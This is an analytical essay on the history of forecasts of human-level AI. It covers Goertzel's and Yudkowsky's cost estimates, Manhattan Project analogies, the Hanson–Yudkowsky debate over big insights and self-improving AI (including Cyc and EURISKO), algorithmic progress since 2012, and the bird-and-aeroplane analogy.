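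The salaries are the most certain part of the budget and the research is the least. Goertzel acknowledged that the team would have to solve several problems as hard as a doctoral thesis. He trusted his experience to tell the solvable ones from "intractable conundrums", and expected that if all the parts worked roughly as planned, the whole would be intelligent. But a project with a 90 per cent chance of solving each of ten independent problems has only about a 35 per cent chance of solving them all. Even if it did, putting the parts together might not produce intelligence.

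### What Webmind had already tried

Goertzel said that all his projections assumed adequate funding, which he rarely had, so they are hard to test. The exception was Webmind, a company he founded with some friends in 1997. He recalled that a team of 45 worked on general AI there between 1998 and 2001. The money ran out when technology shares collapsed, and the company closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel described the bankruptcy a week later in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001).

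If Webmind employed all 45 of those people for three years, it put 135 person-years into general AI. That would have been close to the 165 person-years in Goertzel's 2010 budget, but Webmind did not produce an AI with a toddler's abilities. Its staff wrote a good deal of the code. Several dozen of them kept working unpaid after the closure, and in 2001 Goertzel thought they would be there "soon enough".

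Webmind failed for lack of money and its successors learned from its mistakes, so its failure does not show that the design was wrong. It is better evidence about the estimates. In 2010 Goertzel described CogPrime as the design he had been refining since about 1996, and estimated that his team had implemented perhaps 40 per cent of it and needed another five years. He also pointed out that 40 per cent of a brain does not do 40 per cent of what a brain does. Counting the finished parts therefore does not show a builder how far away the goal is.

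The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a more general reason to distrust such schedules. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he explained that he did not devote his life to the Singularity, because there were "vastly easier prerequisite questions" that nobody knew how to answer. His field, the theory of computation, had accustomed him to problems that people can state precisely but have no idea how to solve. A list of tasks helps to estimate a project's cost only if the people who write it know what the tasks are.

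Critics also replied directly to Goertzel. One doubted that anybody took the five-year figure seriously, and thought that AI researchers would first need to understand how the brain works. A programmer who had worked on OpenCog complained that it had too many philosophers and too few engineers, and that after years of effort it "does nothing". Goertzel answered that companies were using parts of it to make predictions for power grids and to analyse English text, and that it could control a virtual dog that learned new behaviour. The programmer soon returned to the project and fixed several bugs. Goertzel's examples refute the claim that OpenCog did nothing, but useful parts are weak evidence that the whole system would think. Goertzel agreed that the integrated system needed more work.

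His answer about the timing was better. He wrote that it was not critical whether the work took 2, 5 or 15 years, although 50 or 1,000 would be more serious. He was much more confident that a few years of well-funded work would produce something impressive enough for the world to notice, and he promised dramatic progress in three to five years. On this view, the $25 million is the price of an experiment, which a donor could judge by whether that progress appeared. That is a reasonable way to fund uncertain research, but it makes the budget an estimate of the cost of finding out whether the design was promising, which is much easier to predict than the cost of building a mind.

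Goertzel and Yudkowsky both stood to gain from low estimates, since donors are unlikely to fund a project expected to take two centuries. Goertzel said he had examined himself for wishful thinking and did not believe he was deluded. Donors could not check this, and he complained that the AI expert at their local university was likely to tell them human-level AI was centuries away. Such an expert had no funding at stake but had probably not studied Goertzel's design.

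### Manhattan Projects and Sputniks

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, attracted AI forecasters because it turned money into a scientific achievement in about three years. McCarthy asked for 0.3 of a Manhattan Project along with his 1.7 Einsteins. A fuller version of the remark adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, and Guillén Torres dates it to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky hoped other researchers had already supplied some of the genius. He aspired to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI", and thought one Drexler and another 0.3 Manhattan Projects might be enough.

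McCarthy's list puts the scientists before the money, and the history of the atomic bomb supports that order. When the US Army took charge of the project in 1942, physicists had known for three years that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and that this releases more neutrons, which can split others. They had also roughly estimated how much material a bomb would need. Hard problems remained, especially in detonating plutonium, but more than 90% of the project's $2 billion went on building factories and producing uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work best, so the Army built plants for several at once. The same money could not have bought a bomb in 1900, because nobody knew then that neutrons existed.

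Money can therefore buy speed once people know what they have to make and have good reason to expect some of their methods to work. Yudkowsky later recalled that between 1996 and 2000 he had wanted to try every approach to AI that looked as if it might work, preferably all at once in a Manhattan Project. If ten approaches each have a 5 per cent chance of success, and the chances are independent, at least one will succeed about 40 per cent of the time. But trying all ten is hardly better than trying one if they all need the same missing idea. The Army's methods of separating uranium all relied on a known difference in weight between two kinds of uranium atom. Nobody had comparable grounds for thinking that any of the AI methods of 2000 would produce a mind.

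Goertzel believed he already had the design, so he needed only enough money to carry it out, not a Manhattan Project. To get the money, he had to convince investors. He hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration that would make people take AGI seriously, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight in 1957. He knew this was circular, because he needed funding to build the demonstration that would attract the funding. He found that investors were used to taking large risks, but only of familiar kinds. Drug companies wanted to see a treatment work in mice, and hedge funds wanted to see a trading program succeed on past data.

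Sputnik was also a more complete demonstration than a machine toddler would have been. It showed that a rocket could put a satellite into orbit, and the United States launched its own satellite less than four months later because its engineers had suitable rockets almost ready. A machine toddler would have shown only that a machine could match a toddler, so investors would still have had to guess how much more an adult would cost. Rival teams could have spent their money well only if they understood why the toddler worked.

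Yudkowsky later used the Manhattan Project for a different purpose, as a model for isolating AI research. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he suggested "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere" as a way to handle AI if he ruled the world. The isolation would let researchers share their work without bringing dangerous AI closer by publishing it.

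### The sums of 2025 and 2026

Companies have since spent far more than any of these estimates. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. At that rate, they spent the equivalent of Goertzel's five-year budget about every half hour. The Manhattan Project cost over $30 billion in today's money, so their spending that year would have covered more than ten Manhattan Projects.

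These figures measure something different from Goertzel's. Capital spending goes on buildings, chips and electrical equipment that last for years, and much of it serves paying customers, some of whom want ordinary computing rather than AI. The total also covers four competitors that are often building the same things. Goertzel priced the work of one research team, and 86 per cent of his budget was for salaries.

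The costs of a single AI developer, OpenAI, are a closer comparison. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $21 billion for the quarter. That is more than 800 times Goertzel's $25 million, though this figure, too, includes the cost of running AI for customers.

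The companies did not build Goertzel's design, so even an exact figure for their research spending would not show that his price was too low. They trained large neural networks, which improve fairly predictably with more computing power, so they could make progress by building data centres, much as the Army had obtained uranium by building factories. There may have been a cheaper route that nobody took. Goertzel had expected a few hundred ordinary four-processor machines to be enough for his artificial toddler, and thought that if it needed 5,000, the money would be easy to find once he had something to show.

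## A few big insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both assumed that one small team could supply the ideas that AI still lacked. This is possible if only a few ideas are missing, however hard each one is. If there are many thousands, even a brilliant team would take far too long to find them all. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which was the case on the Extropians list in September 1998, and again on the blog Overcoming Bias ten years later.

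### The one-page test

Yudkowsky expected his seed AI to overtake people suddenly. On 8 September 1998 Hanson objected that people already had long experience of growing intelligence, and that this growth had not been sudden. A six-year-old might call someone smart for knowing and being able to do many things. By that standard, Hanson argued, people are vastly smarter than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, mainly because they have accumulated many small improvements. He called easy improvements with large effects "big wins" and said they are very rare.

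Yudkowsky replied that AI's history consisted of "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He named five wins. HEARSAY II, a speech-recognition program, replaced a hierarchy of procedures with many small ones that all read and changed the same data. David Marr's theory of vision builds complex features out of simple ones. Neural networks use many small trainable parts to learn patterns that nobody has to program explicitly. The program Copycat builds analogies from smaller correspondences. EURISKO can improve its rules of thumb by applying them to themselves.

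Hanson (1998) then argued in *Singularity* that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could put them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this was plainly false, he concluded that expertise in AI consists largely of little insights that take years of reading and experience to collect.

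Yudkowsky answered with general relativity, which he summarized in two sentences: "Gravity isn't a force, it's a curvature of space-time", and an object in free fall follows a straight line through four dimensions. Understanding this takes years, but he called it one complex insight rather than a bundle of little ones. He said it was an insight into science, a very complex structure that contains many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones.

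This is a good answer to the test as Hanson stated it, because an idea can be short and still take years to learn. But it also concedes much of Hanson's point. Einstein could use a geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had developed over the previous sixty years, and a reader who doesn't know that geometry can't calculate anything from the two sentences. One insight was enough only because other people had already done so much of the work. To apply the example to AI, Yudkowsky would have had to show that the field had a comparable body of theory in 1998 that one insight could complete.

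Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, doubted that the five were big wins. Neural-network research had begun in the 1940s, McCluskey wrote, and it was still hard to prove that the work had brought AI any closer. Marr had changed how researchers thought about vision but had not suddenly improved the software people used. The three programs did not seem to him worth serious consideration. If advances like these were going to produce the Singularity, he wrote, the average person would not notice for "a century or so".

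On 23 September, Hanson argued that AI researchers had found the big ideas early and then found fewer and fewer of them. He expected some big wins to keep appearing, because they had to wait for computers fast enough to test them, but he said none had made AI programs ten times more productive on average. Yudkowsky more or less agreed with this as a description of the past and present. He denied only that researchers had already found all the big wins they needed to reach the human level. By this point they disagreed mainly about ideas nobody had had yet, which were hard to settle by discussing past systems such as HEARSAY II.

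Yudkowsky also appealed to biology, having seen a press release about the geneticist H. Allen Orr's theory that a few large mutations account for much of adaptation. Hanson (1998) read the paper itself and reported in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* that it assumes a sudden change in the environment, followed by a long period without change. The population then takes large steps towards the new optimum and smaller ones as it gets close. If the optimum drifts slowly instead, the large steps disappear. So the theory assumes sudden change and can't be evidence for it. Curt Adams added that even a rapid burst of evolution seldom brings a jump in ability. He gave the example of the African lakes, where many new fish species had evolved but all were still fish.

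### EURISKO and Cyc

The two men disagreed most directly about Douglas Lenat, the computer scientist who wrote EURISKO. In the mid-1970s Lenat had written AM, a program that explored mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and a few hundred rules of thumb for making new concepts and judging which were interesting. AM rediscovered counting numbers, multiplication and primes, then produced little more of interest. Lenat thought it had run out of suitable rules, since rules that work well for sets help little with primes.

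EURISKO was meant to fix this by inventing new rules as it went, but its progress also levelled off. Its most famous success was in a 1981 tournament of a science-fiction war game, in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. EURISKO won with a fleet of small, slow, heavily armed ships, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat had looked through its results each morning and steered it towards the promising ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit.

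Lenat concluded that such programs stop learning because they know too little. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences, so the more they know, the more they can learn. They proposed that people give a program, Cyc, its starting knowledge by typing in the contents of an encyclopaedia, along with the common sense that the encyclopaedia's writers assume every reader has. One of their examples was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." To see the connection, a reader has to know that Wellington was still alive and that news of famous people travels, especially to their old enemies.

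They also estimated the labour. A one-volume desk encyclopaedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a single paragraph, and they assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. With 200 working days in a year, this comes to

30,000 / 200 = 150 person-years.

By Lenat and his colleagues' figures, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* has nine times as many articles, each five times as long, so at the same rate it would take 6,750 person-years. Their smaller estimate depended on articles needing fewer new common-sense entries as the work went on. In autumn 1985 a typical article required dozens, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one for every ten articles. They allowed about a decade for the project.

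Lenat started the project in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success", because he saw no alternative. He thought that about a million rules would be enough for the program to begin learning more for itself, by reading, in the mid-1990s. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports that after ten years the project had used "a person-century of effort". The staff had written about a million rules by hand, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. The project had therefore taken roughly the time and labour Lenat had planned, and in 1995 his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

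Cyc never came to learn mostly on its own. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the project's total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about 15,000 assertions per person-year, compared with about 10,000 in the first decade. The counts are rough, since the company may have changed what it counted, but the rate would have risen far more if Cyc had started to teach itself. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence, and noted that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

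In 1998 Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky had listed EURISKO as a big win but ignored the lesson its author, Lenat, drew from it. According to Hanson, Lenat had concluded that researchers had found most of the big wins and now had to collect a great many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong." He thought Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed when he tried to use a lot of smaller ones.

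Lenat and Yudkowsky could draw opposite lessons from EURISKO because it had done well with one idea and then stalled. The stall shows that the idea was not enough, but not whether the program lacked knowledge, as Lenat thought, or a further idea, as Yudkowsky thought. Cyc directly tested Lenat's answer, and by 1998 it was going badly enough to count in favour of Yudkowsky's.

Hanson went on defending Cyc. In 2001 he quoted an article about a Pentagon test in which, according to Lenat's company, Cyc had scored better than a dozen other AI systems put together. In "I Heart Cyc", a December 2008 blog post, he called Lenat's view reasonable and the collection of knowledge spectacular in size and scope. If knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc hardly knew anything. He argued that replacing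 every English word in it with a random label would leave almost nothing to connect its statements with the world, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after the same change.

One of Hanson's claims in that discussion has since been tested. He thought programs that could use Cyc's orderly statements should be feasible well before programs that could use ordinary human writing. The reverse happened. Language models learned from enormous quantities of ordinary writing, and their developers didn't need Cyc.

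By then Cyc had a poor reputation among machine-learning researchers. Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", a phrase repeated in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Cyc did have some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes how Cyc spotted a possible case of insider dealing. It could infer that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other.

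Lenat made his last case for Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus a month before Lenat died. They complained that language models produce plausible answers that are not always correct. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies. They proposed combining such models with a system like Cyc that can show each step of its reasoning. The fault was real, but developers have mostly dealt with it by training the models further.

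Lenat was still right that a program needs a huge amount of general knowledge before it can learn much more, and the successful programs do have it. His mistake was to think that people would have to write it down, one rule at a time.

### Using up the easy improvements

Even if progress depends on many small insights, it need not be slow. John Clark, another member of the list, asked what would happen if AI needed a billion of them but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied that he would first want to hear why the rate would rise like that. Yudkowsky thought positive feedback would cause it, because a more intelligent program is better at making itself more intelligent.

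Hanson (1998), in *AI big wins*, pointed out that people had lived with positive feedback for a long time without any such explosion. Hanson put Yudkowsky's claim into equations to find out what it was. An AI has computing power *P*, a level of optimisation *O* (how fast and compact its code is) and intelligence *I*. If it spends all its time making itself more intelligent, then d*I*/d*t* = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*), where *C* is an unknown function.

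Yudkowsky accepted the translation but preferred to think in steps. With *P* and *O* fixed, a first gain in intelligence lets the AI make a second, and so on. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the total is twice the first gain. If each is nine-tenths of the one before, the total is ten times the first, and if the gains never shrink, there is no limit. He therefore thought that for "any reasonable function" the curve would be either flat or sharp, so the AI would either stall or take off.

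Hanson answered that this depends on the shape of *C*, and he was right. Suppose intelligence starts at 1. If it grows at a rate equal to its own square root, it makes steady progress and reaches 36 after ten units of time. If it grows at a rate equal to itself, it reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If the rate is its square, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. All three are cases of positive feedback, so to predict an explosion, Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect something like the third, and he had not given one.

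A few hours later Hanson offered a reason to expect slower progress. He imagined that the AI keeps a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which will either fail or make it 10 per cent better. As it improves, it can test and carry out each idea faster. But it will have started with the easiest and most promising ideas, so each later success comes after more failures and takes more work.

A modest difference in how quickly the problems get harder can separate stagnation from an explosion in an AI's self-improvement. Suppose that every success makes the AI work 10 per cent faster. If the next success also takes 10 per cent more work, the two effects cancel, and improvements arrive at regular intervals. If it takes 20 per cent more work, each improvement takes about 9 per cent longer than the last, and the twenty-fifth takes about eight times as long as the first. If it takes only 5 per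 cent more, the intervals shrink so fast that the AI makes infinitely many improvements in 22 times the period it needed for the first. Hanson asked why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder, when this had not happened in similar cases such as the improvement of computer hardware.

Yudkowsky welcomed this argument. He agreed that a mind of fixed intelligence would use up its good ideas in this way, and thought AM and EURISKO had done so. But he expected a seed AI to change the mind that was producing the ideas. He argued that human science advances fairly steadily because it draws on many people of different ability, and occasionally a genius gets it past an obstacle. He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists had exactly the same intelligence. They would discover Newton's physics only when all of them became Newtons, and would then get no further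 until they all became Einsteins. He thought an AI would likewise either reach the next level on its own or stay where it was until a programmer helped it.

Hanson thought the same problem would return at the higher level, since programmers also try their best ideas for a new design first. Yudkowsky explained that he meant the levels an AI reaches by itself, where each jump in intelligence lets it write a new list. Hanson granted this, but said that other familiar kinds of growth also bring new ideas to the list and had rarely sped up in the way Yudkowsky described. Hanson felt by then that they were "going in circles", and he asked whether anyone had an argument that this case should be different, since the potential for explosive growth was always there.

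Yudkowsky did have part of an argument. In Hanson's cases, the people who wrote the new lists had much the same brains as the people who wrote the old ones, so those cases are weaker evidence about a mind that improves its own brain. But this only shows that an AI's new lists might be better than a human society's. The outcome depends on whether they would be better by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems, and nobody had measured either the improvement or the difficulty.

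### What else a forecast could rest on

Throughout the exchange, Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether Hanson could justifiably reason from past cases. Hanson had asked at the start where Yudkowsky drew his conclusions from, "if not by analogy with other intelligence growth processes?" Yudkowsky answered that he was explaining how he thought his own design would work. He argued that evolution improves brains, which do not redesign themselves, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He said "this is not a time for analogic reasoning" because nothing like a seed AI had existed.

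Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was drawing an analogy after all, to his own impression of the history of AI. Yudkowsky denied this and said he was "simulating the behavior of a highly abstract system". Simulation does differ from analogy, since an engineer calculates whether a new bridge will stand rather than just looking for a similar one. But the engineer relies on the measured strength of steel, and Yudkowsky had no comparable measurements for minds. He had only programs like EURISKO to judge by when estimating how hard each stage would be. He labelled the later part of his projection as guesses, and ended by saying that his own assumptions were probably flawed too.

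Hanson also applied his method to Yudkowsky. As far as Hanson could tell, Yudkowsky expected big wins because he had come up with great, largely untested designs. Hanson asked whether he knew how stereotypical this was of young people new to AI. Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen, said he did, but thought he differed from the stereotype because he had "whole toolboxes" of design principles and no great attachment to any one of them. Hanson compared him to a gunslinger who knows that most gunslingers are dead before winter, but points out how many guns he has. Yudkowsky's better reply was that every now and then some youngster is right, which is true and compatible with Hanson's advice to bet against any particular one.

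They resumed the argument in late 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed in 1962 that a team could build better computer tools, then use them to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It would be hard to find a small group that better understood where computing was going. Yet the team's tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders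 and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison overlooked that Engelbart's tools helped his staff without changing their brains. He thought human brains succeeded where Engelbart failed because each improvement to them fed more directly into the next. Engelbart's failure is good evidence against a small team's chances of winning with better software, but weaker evidence if that software does the team's thinking.

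In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson defended his use of past cases. Yudkowsky had often argued against reasoning from surface similarity, and Hanson agreed that a random similarity is worthless. But he argued that all reasoning ignores some details and keeps others. A few features of a hammer, such as its length and the weight of its head, are enough to work out how hard it hits. Whether another object will hit as hard depends on the same features, however different it looks. Hanson wanted to forecast AI with abstractions that had already proved useful elsewhere, including those that economists use to study growth and innovation.

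Yudkowsky answered in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that Hanson's conclusion depends mostly on his choice of abstraction. Hanson used the word "singularity" for the arrival of human brains, farming and industry, as well as for self-improving AI. Anyone who accepts that these four belong together has very nearly accepted his conclusion. Yudkowsky wanted to reason from causes instead. For example, one person may predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, but someone who knows what it does to nerves and muscles could predict this even if nobody had ever drunk it.

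Knowledge of causes is better when it is available, but in this example it comes from well-tested chemistry. In 2008 nobody had a tested theory of how minds improve themselves. Others could at least check Hanson's past cases, but he had very few. By his own count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in all of human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and three cases can't rule out a fourth of a different kind.

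### Cities, theorems and Mars

In 2010 Hanson argued that minds are like cities, full of parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, and are therefore best improved gradually. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, mainly because of how the city is organised, which nobody understands very well. So someone might hope to discover a deep theory of cities, design a vastly better one and grow rich enough to take over the world. Hanson observed that nobody worries about this, because people think a city works well by getting a great many details right, and that no single theory could supply them all.

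Comparing minds to cities makes Hanson's view clear but gives little reason to believe it. He inferred that minds are hard to redesign wholesale because, like cities, they have many interdependent parts. But general theories have explained many things with interdependent parts. A living cell is at least as intricate as a city, and biologists who learned the genetic code could make sense of a great deal of it at once. A fairly simple procedure may produce a grown mind as complicated as New York.

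A contributor to LessWrong described the same disagreement later that year. He accepted most of what Yudkowsky and his colleagues said about the importance of making AI safe, but could not believe that AGI was only decades away. He thought they treated it like one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar maths problems, which a few people in a basement might solve with one insight. To him it seemed more like colonising Mars, a daunting engineering project that would take a century or two.

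These analogies lead to quite different estimates. Nobody can schedule the proof of a theorem, which may come next year from one person or not for two centuries. A Mars colony would be slow and expensive, but planners could roughly estimate its cost by adding up the parts. Another reader objected that planners could not do this for AI, because nobody could list the tasks involved in building a mind as they could list rockets, fuel and life support for Mars.

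The contributor replied that he could, more or less. He thought an AGI would consist of thousands or even millions of narrow programs. Yudkowsky asked what would turn them into a mind, "besides 'then a miracle occurs'". The contributor expected that a large enough collection would simply be a general intelligence, though he thought one with only 900 programs might be no more than a chess-playing, web-searching squirrel. Yudkowsky then asked whether a thousand species with a thousand different abilities could match a human if they cooperated. Someone else doubted that combining the abilities of the archer fish, which shoots down insects with jets of water, and the chameleon, which moves its eyes independently, would ever produce an animal that can read.

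The contributor said the parts could, if something sufficiently clever had arranged how they cooperate. Most of the difficulty then lies in arranging them. If nobody knows how to combine the parts, doing so may require the insight he hoped to do without.

### Large steps and small ones since 2012

Most of the progress in AI since about 2012 has come from one family of methods, large neural networks trained on a lot of data. Neural networks were on Yudkowsky's 1998 list of five ideas, though McCluskey doubted that they helped. The other four ideas have contributed much less. The people who expected a general method were right on this point, since a single network now learns to translate, write code and answer medical questions. The leading systems of 2026 are not made of thousands of narrow programs written separately and joined together.

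Researchers had worked on neural networks for seventy years before computers and datasets were large enough to show what the networks could do, so they did not come from a sudden insight. This fits Hanson's remark that some big wins have to wait for hardware.

Hanson's one-page test now gives a mixed result. Most large language models use the transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017 that can relate each word of a passage directly to the words around it. The main recipe is to train a very large transformer to predict the next word of an enormous amount of text, then train it further on tasks and on people's judgements of its answers. That recipe easily fits on a page, and a competent programmer can follow it to build a small model that works. But nobody could build a leading model from the page alone, because that also takes a large staff who know a great deal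 about preparing data, running thousands of processors together and noticing when training is going wrong.

Better methods have been at least as important as bigger computers. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the models his company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. GPT-3 took about 10^23 in 2020, so the computation used to train models like these grew by less than a factor of 3.2 a year, well below the estimated sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

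The annual rate does not settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because a sixfold gain could come from one big improvement or from nineteen of Hanson's 10 per cent improvements. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations of that period from small models, measured how much worse the models became, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size. When they extrapolated to the largest models, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of the gain they could explain.

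This result favours Yudkowsky's view that a few ideas account for most of the progress, and it is a clear exception to Hanson's rule that no single improvement gives a tenfold gain. But it relies on extrapolating from small experiments to very large models, and it stops in 2023, before much of the progress that Kaplan described. Later gains may have come in smaller steps.

But large steps have not let a small team leave everyone else behind. In 2008 Hanson listed features of an industry that affect the size of its leader's advantage. He and Yudkowsky agreed that "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, makes the advantage larger, and that leaks of information make it smaller. The transformer was one of those crucial choices, but Google's researchers published it and their competitors adopted it.

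Finding such ideas has also taken a lot of computing power, which Kaplan called "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Thinking hard isn't enough, because researchers have to try out ideas, many of which fail, much as Hanson's imaginary AI works through its list. At a small scale the transformer is only slightly better than what came before, so a team with a few ordinary computers and $300,000, which was all Yudkowsky asked for in 2000, could have thought of it and seen no particular reason to keep it.

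## Birds, aeroplanes and thinking machines

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not agree on which past cases resemble AI closely enough to learn from. Other people probably chose the aeroplane most often. Long before anyone built a flying machine, birds showed that heavy bodies can fly, just as brains show that matter can think. The aeroplane that worked had no feathers and did not flap its wings.

People have drawn four different conclusions from the analogy with flight: that machines will be able to think, that thinking machines need not resemble brains, that AI researchers should look for general principles instead of imitating people, and that experts will not see success coming. Each conclusion depends on a different assumption about intelligence, so the analogy may support one conclusion but not another.

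### Real flight and real thought

Paul Armer, who worked on computing at the RAND Corporation, compared thinking machines with flying machines in an early 1960s paper on attitudes to intelligent machines. He suggested treating intelligence as a continuum and asking how far along it a machine was, instead of whether the machine could think.

By the 1980s the comparison had become an answer to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program only shuffles symbols and understands nothing, however well it behaves. He mocked the idea that a contraption of old beer cans would have a mind if it ran the right program. In *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans*, Yazdani and Whitby (1987) replied by comparing intelligent objects with flying objects. They argued that a bird made of beer cans would really be flying if it stayed in the air.

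The aeroplane analogy answers Searle only if a machine that performs well enough is really thinking, just as a machine that stays in the air is really flying. Searle could reply that a program is more like a flight simulator, which can reproduce every detail of a flight without leaving the ground. The analogy doesn't show which comparison is right. But the dispute makes little difference to estimates of human-level AI, which concern the work a machine can do. A valid proof is just as useful to mathematicians if the program that found it understands nothing.

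In 2010 Boing Boing quoted a satire by the webcomic *Dresden Codak* that used the analogy to mock the sceptics. In it, a learned bird defines true flight as feathered locomotion with flapping wings, and dismisses gliders as a technical marvel. It will accept that a machine has achieved "Strong A.F." (artificial flight) only if the machine passes the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. The satire fairly criticises anyone who defines intelligence by its human details, but it doesn't answer those who merely think that machines can't yet do the work, because its readers already know that aeroplanes succeeded.

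An existence proof is almost useless for estimating difficulty. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds as closely as anyone, but the Wright brothers did not fly until 384 years after his death.

### Doing without the feathers

Hayes and Ford pointed out in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) that when nobody knew how birds flew, it made sense for early inventors to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which parts were essential. Flying always seemed to involve feathers and flapping, and for all anyone knew the beak kept the bird stable. Inventors were still copying birds at the turn of the twentieth century, when one patented a flying suit with feathered wings, and a textbook of aeroplane design still included flapping wings in 1911.

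Hayes and Ford thought that Turing's imitation game had led AI into the same habit. To pass as a person, a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people. One winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on Turing's game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

The argument rests on the assumptions that intelligence can be produced in more than one way and that the features an engineer leaves out are not essential. Flight turned out to require some kind of lifting surface but not feathers. An inventor in 1800 could not have told which was essential by looking at a bird. Similarly, an AI researcher cannot tell from the aeroplane's lack of feathers whether a mind can do without emotions, a body or a childhood.

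It also matters how much of the animal's ability the machine has to match. Hayes and Ford noted that aeroplanes fly at three times the speed of sound, but that probably none will ever land on the branch of a tree or scoop a swimming fish from the ocean. They were happy with this because they wanted AI to produce tools that extend human thinking, and they looked forward to owning several "idiot savants" for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. But no aeroplane has had a bird's full range of abilities, so the history of flight is a better precedent for useful machines with uneven abilities than for human-level ones.

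The AI researcher Luc Steels compared the Turing test to trying to build a flying machine by making something indistinguishable from a bird. When members of the Extropians list discussed this in August 2002, one replied that a machine indistinguishable from a bird would certainly be a flying machine. That is right, and it shows that passing the Turing test may be good evidence of intelligence even though failing is poor evidence against it.

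### A theory of lift

Hayes and Ford also argued that engineers made rapid progress only after they stopped imitating nature. The Wrights solved the problems of power, lift, sideways balance and steering one at a time, using unnatural devices such as box kites and launching catapults. Experiments with artificial wings led to the idea of the airfoil, a cross-section that gives a lot of lift for little drag. Only then could people recognise a gull's wing as an airfoil. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, agreed that our understanding of bird flight came from aerodynamics and not the other way round. He wanted AI to have a comparable account of intelligence that did not refer to people or machines.

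What the Wrights had can be written down. In the units of their time, the lift on a wing in pounds is

lift = *k* × area in square feet × (speed in miles per hour)² × lift coefficient,

where *k* is a constant that depends on the density of air, and the coefficient depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. They measured coefficients by testing small model wings in a wind tunnel. Their 1903 aeroplane had about 510 square feet of wing and flew at about 30 miles an hour through the air. With *k* = 0.0033 and a coefficient of 0.49, this gives

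0.0033 × 510 × 30² × 0.49 ≈ 740 pounds,

which is roughly what the machine and its pilot weighed.

For the lesson to apply to AI, intelligence must obey general laws that hold for both brains and computers, as the lift equation holds for both feathered and metal wings. People must also be able to find those laws early enough to use them. Hayes and Ford believed that computer science already supplied the theory. It supplies some, since computer scientists can prove that certain problems need at least a certain number of steps. But in 1995 nobody had an equation for calculating a program's intelligence from measurements of it.

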